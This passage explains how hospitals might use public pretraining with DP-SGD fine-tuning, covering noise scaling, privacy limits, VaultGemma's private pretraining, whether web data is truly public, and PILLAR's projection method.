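In practice, most hospitals would start with a neural network that someone else has trained on a large public collection. They would then fine-tune it on private records with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of about B private records and compute the gradient of the loss on each one, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce that record's loss.
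2. Shorten every gradient longer than C to length C, so that no record can have a large effect.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by B.
4. Change the parameters by a small step against the result.

Privacy depends on σ, on the share of records in each batch and on the number of steps, but not on the number of parameters d. The length of the noise vector does grow with d, and is about σC√d/B. If σ = 1 and B = 1,000, a model with a million parameters receives noise of length C at every step, which is the maximum length of the average clipped gradient. A single layer that maps 2,048 features to ten classes has about 20,000 parameters, and its noise has length 0.14·C.

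Pretraining helps in two ways. The hospital can freeze most of the network and train only the last layer, which greatly reduces d, the number of trained parameters, in the √d/(nε) bound. Training also starts closer to a good solution, so it takes fewer steps. This reduces the noise needed at each step, because for a fixed privacy guarantee the noise variance must grow in proportion to the number of steps.

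*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) starts from the observation that pretraining improves private models far more than ordinary ones. It explains this by dividing training into two phases, in which the algorithm first finds a good region of the parameter space and then solves an easier problem inside it. Noise makes the first phase especially hard, but that phase can use public data instead. According to Setlur and colleagues, the paper also gives a non-convex problem in which high accuracy requires public data.

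Public pretraining has produced large gains on benchmarks. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without pretraining, the best private model reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while a non-private model trained on the same images reached at least 86.7%. A model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% after private fine-tuning, at the much stricter ε = 1. The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that privately fine-tuning the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 reduces accuracy only modestly.

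Choosing a smaller set of parameters to train doesn't always require public data. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) uses a short private warm-up to identify the parameters with the largest gradients, then trains only those. In its measurements, 10% of the parameters accounted for 86.4% of the total squared gradient. Leaving out the others helps in a given step if it removes more squared noise than squared gradient. On retinal images from diabetes patients, ordinary DP-SGD almost stopped detecting the rarer classes, and the new method partly restored detection. Unlike public pretraining, however, the warm-up uses part of the privacy budget.

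### What pretraining does not avoid

If the pretraining data carry no information about where the patients' records lie, the pretrained network is part of the learning algorithm, and the bounds for fully private learners apply to the whole procedure. The last layer is a linear rule, so for any number of private records, training it privately fails on some populations. Fine-tuning works in practice because good features usually separate the classes by a wide margin, but such a margin is not guaranteed for a new kind of patient.

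Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, study one pass through the data in M steps. They measure privacy by how well an attacker who sees every noisy update can tell whether the data contain a particular record. They show that either the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2·ln M) or the attacker does well. For M = 1,000, either σ is at least 0.27 or the attacker can keep the false-alarm and missed-detection rates both below 28%. With a million steps, the threshold for σ falls only to 0.19.

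The threshold doesn't depend on the starting model or the number of parameters, but pretraining makes the same noise less harmful. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker in the definition of privacy, since a real attacker who sees only the final model has much less information.

### Whether web data are public

Fine-tuning with differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning records. The pretrained network may have memorised parts of its own training data, and the guarantee does not prevent the final model from revealing them. The definition of a semi-private learner assumes that the public sample needs no protection, but provides no way to check this.

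Tramèr and colleagues argue that publicly available data collected from the web often still needs privacy protection. People may post contact details with a research paper so that readers can write to them, without expecting a model to repeat the details elsewhere. Others upload sensitive material by accident, or post it about someone else. Researchers withdrew TinyImages, a collection of 80 million web images, on privacy grounds. If a model described as private reveals such data, its makers can only tell the person affected that nobody considered their data worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues fear that this would damage trust in differential privacy generally, including its use for censuses.

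Choosing the public data more carefully can help answer this objection, whereas high accuracy cannot. Tramèr and colleagues mention curated sources such as Wikipedia and data from people who have explicitly agreed to this use, though they leave open whether such data would be as useful as the whole web. The smaller public samples of the semi-private model have clearer sources, such as records that patients agree to share and census records whose confidentiality period has ended.

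The other answer is to pretrain privately. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD on 13 trillion tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.61, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. By the formula above, the noise in each step had length only about 0.04C, despite the billion parameters, because the batches were large. The guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

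The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests, next to two models trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

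The VaultGemma team says its model performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is somewhat larger than the loss due to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

The team also gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some passages.

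The guarantee covers sequences, not people or facts. The same document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and the team counted each copy separately. By group privacy, the guarantee for seven copies is only ε = 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than a million. Someone whose address appears on many web pages has even less formal protection.

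Tramèr and colleagues raise a separate problem, which is that pretraining works best with very large models. These don't run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so people have to send their private data to the company that runs the model, and differential privacy doesn't protect the data from that company. A later version of the paper notes the growing interest in small models that run on people's own devices, which weakens this point.

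### Whether public data resemble sensitive data

Benchmarks may also make pretraining look more useful than it would be for a hospital. A standard test pretrains a model on ImageNet and fine-tunes it privately on CIFAR-10, but every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, the model has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes, and it learns little more from the private data than how to handle blurry pictures. The same criticism applies to the PAC privacy experiment that labelled ImageNet images to train a student model for CIFAR-10.

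Medical data are less likely to resemble anything on the web. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large model, BASIC-L, that without fine-tuning reached only 59.6% accuracy on PCam, a two-class set of medical images. Its developers described this as slightly better than guessing.

Thaker and colleagues reply with experiments on three tasks in which the private data differ greatly from the pretraining data. Features learned from public data still improved private training, which fits their theory. A pretrained model can be useless for a task and still contain features that help in learning it.

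Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, also show theoretically how this can fail. They analyse a small network that learns to recognise images by DP-SGD. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and the rest of the image is noise. The privacy term in their error bound is inversely proportional to a feature's strength relative to the privacy noise, and to the share of images that contain the feature. If two features are equally strong but one appears in 10% of images and the other in 90%, this term is nine times as large for the rarer feature.

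Xu and Chen prove that private fine-tuning gets worse as the features in the pretraining data differ more from those in the private data, and that pretraining may then not help. Their network has only two layers and their features are idealised, so we can't infer from the result how large a difference is too large for a real model. For a hospital, the result suggests checking accuracy separately on patients with rare conditions, because average accuracy can be high even when the model does poorly on them.

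### PILLAR

Pinto, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PILLAR*, use two kinds of public data. A large collection such as ImageNet, which may look nothing like the private data, trains a network that turns each image into 2,048 features. A smaller public sample without labels, from roughly the same population as the private records, then shows which combinations of these features matter. The method works as follows:

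1. Compute the features of the public images and find their top k principal components, the k directions in which they carry the most weight.
2. Project the features of every private image onto these k directions.
3. Train a linear rule on the projected features with DP-SGD.

Ullah and colleagues' algorithm for linear predictors also projects the private inputs, but onto the whole span of the public inputs, whereas PILLAR keeps only the k strongest directions. With k = 40, the noise vector is about one-seventh as long as it would be with all 2,048 features.

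If the classes are separated by a margin γ, and most of the separating direction lies within the top k components, PILLAR needs on the order of √k/(αεγ) private labelled examples, regardless of the original number of features. Projecting onto these components brings no such gain without privacy, where Pinto and colleagues found that it left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

With privacy, the gains were largest when ε was small. The table shows accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.1.

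| Private data | All features | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| Flowers, 16 kinds | 41.2 | 69.3 |
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | 65 | 83 |
| PCam, tissue samples | 75 | 77.5 |
| DermNet, skin conditions | 14 | 19 |

The last three data sets share no classes with ImageNet, so these tests partly address the criticism of the usual benchmarks. The 19% on DermNet is still far too low for clinical use. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.7, the projection improved DP-SGD on the same features only from 84.9% to 85.9%.

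In most of these experiments, the unlabelled public sample was a tenth of the same data set. Pinto and colleagues also tested a real mismatch, using 2,000 images that other researchers had collected later to imitate CIFAR-10. Accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 81.18% instead of 81.21%.

Their theorem allows a much smaller mismatch than this suggests. The probability of any event must differ by less than Δ/14 between the public and private inputs, where Δ is the gap in weight between the k-th direction and the next. The weights add up to 1, so the k-th weight, and therefore Δ, is at most 1/k. For k = 40, the permitted difference is below 0.2%, which no hospital could verify. The theorem also requires on the order of 1/(γΔ)² public inputs. For γ = 0.1 that is at least 160,000, ignoring constants, while in the experiments 1% of CIFAR-10 was enough for 79.9% accuracy. The method works much better on these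 images than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem is little help in predicting when the method will fail.

### Choosing outside data in advance

A hospital would like to know whether an outside data set will help before spending privacy budget or money on it. *Advancing Differential Privacy* cites a method by Gu and colleagues that predicts how useful a public data set will be for private training.

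*High-Dimensional Asymptotics and Dataset Selection for Private Transfer Learning* (Kovačević, Cyffers and colleagues, 2026) makes such predictions from summary statistics, but with the usual roles reversed. The hospital uses its own records without protection, and other institutions add noise to theirs before sharing them. Setting that noise to zero covers the case where the outside data are public, but the method still doesn't protect the hospital's patients.

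Outside data can make an estimate worse if it gets too much weight. Suppose the hospital's own estimate has an average squared error of 1, and an outside estimate has an average squared error of 5 because of privacy noise and a difference in population. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the midpoint of the two estimates has an average squared error of 6/4 = 1.5, which is worse than the hospital's estimate alone. Giving the hospital's estimate five times as much weight as the outside one reduces the error to 5/6, or about 0.83.

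Kovačević and colleagues do this for linear regression with many measurements and several outside sources. Each source gets a weight and a penalty that controls how far its relationship between measurements and outcome may differ from the hospital's. Their formula predicts the error from the sample sizes, the correlations between measurements, the typical size of the differences and the amount of privacy noise. On three real data sets, they compared the predictions with the actual change in error as they added outside data, and used the predictions to select sources. The theory assumes that every source has more records than measurements, and the hospital has to specify how much the populations differ, which is hard to know before seeing the data.
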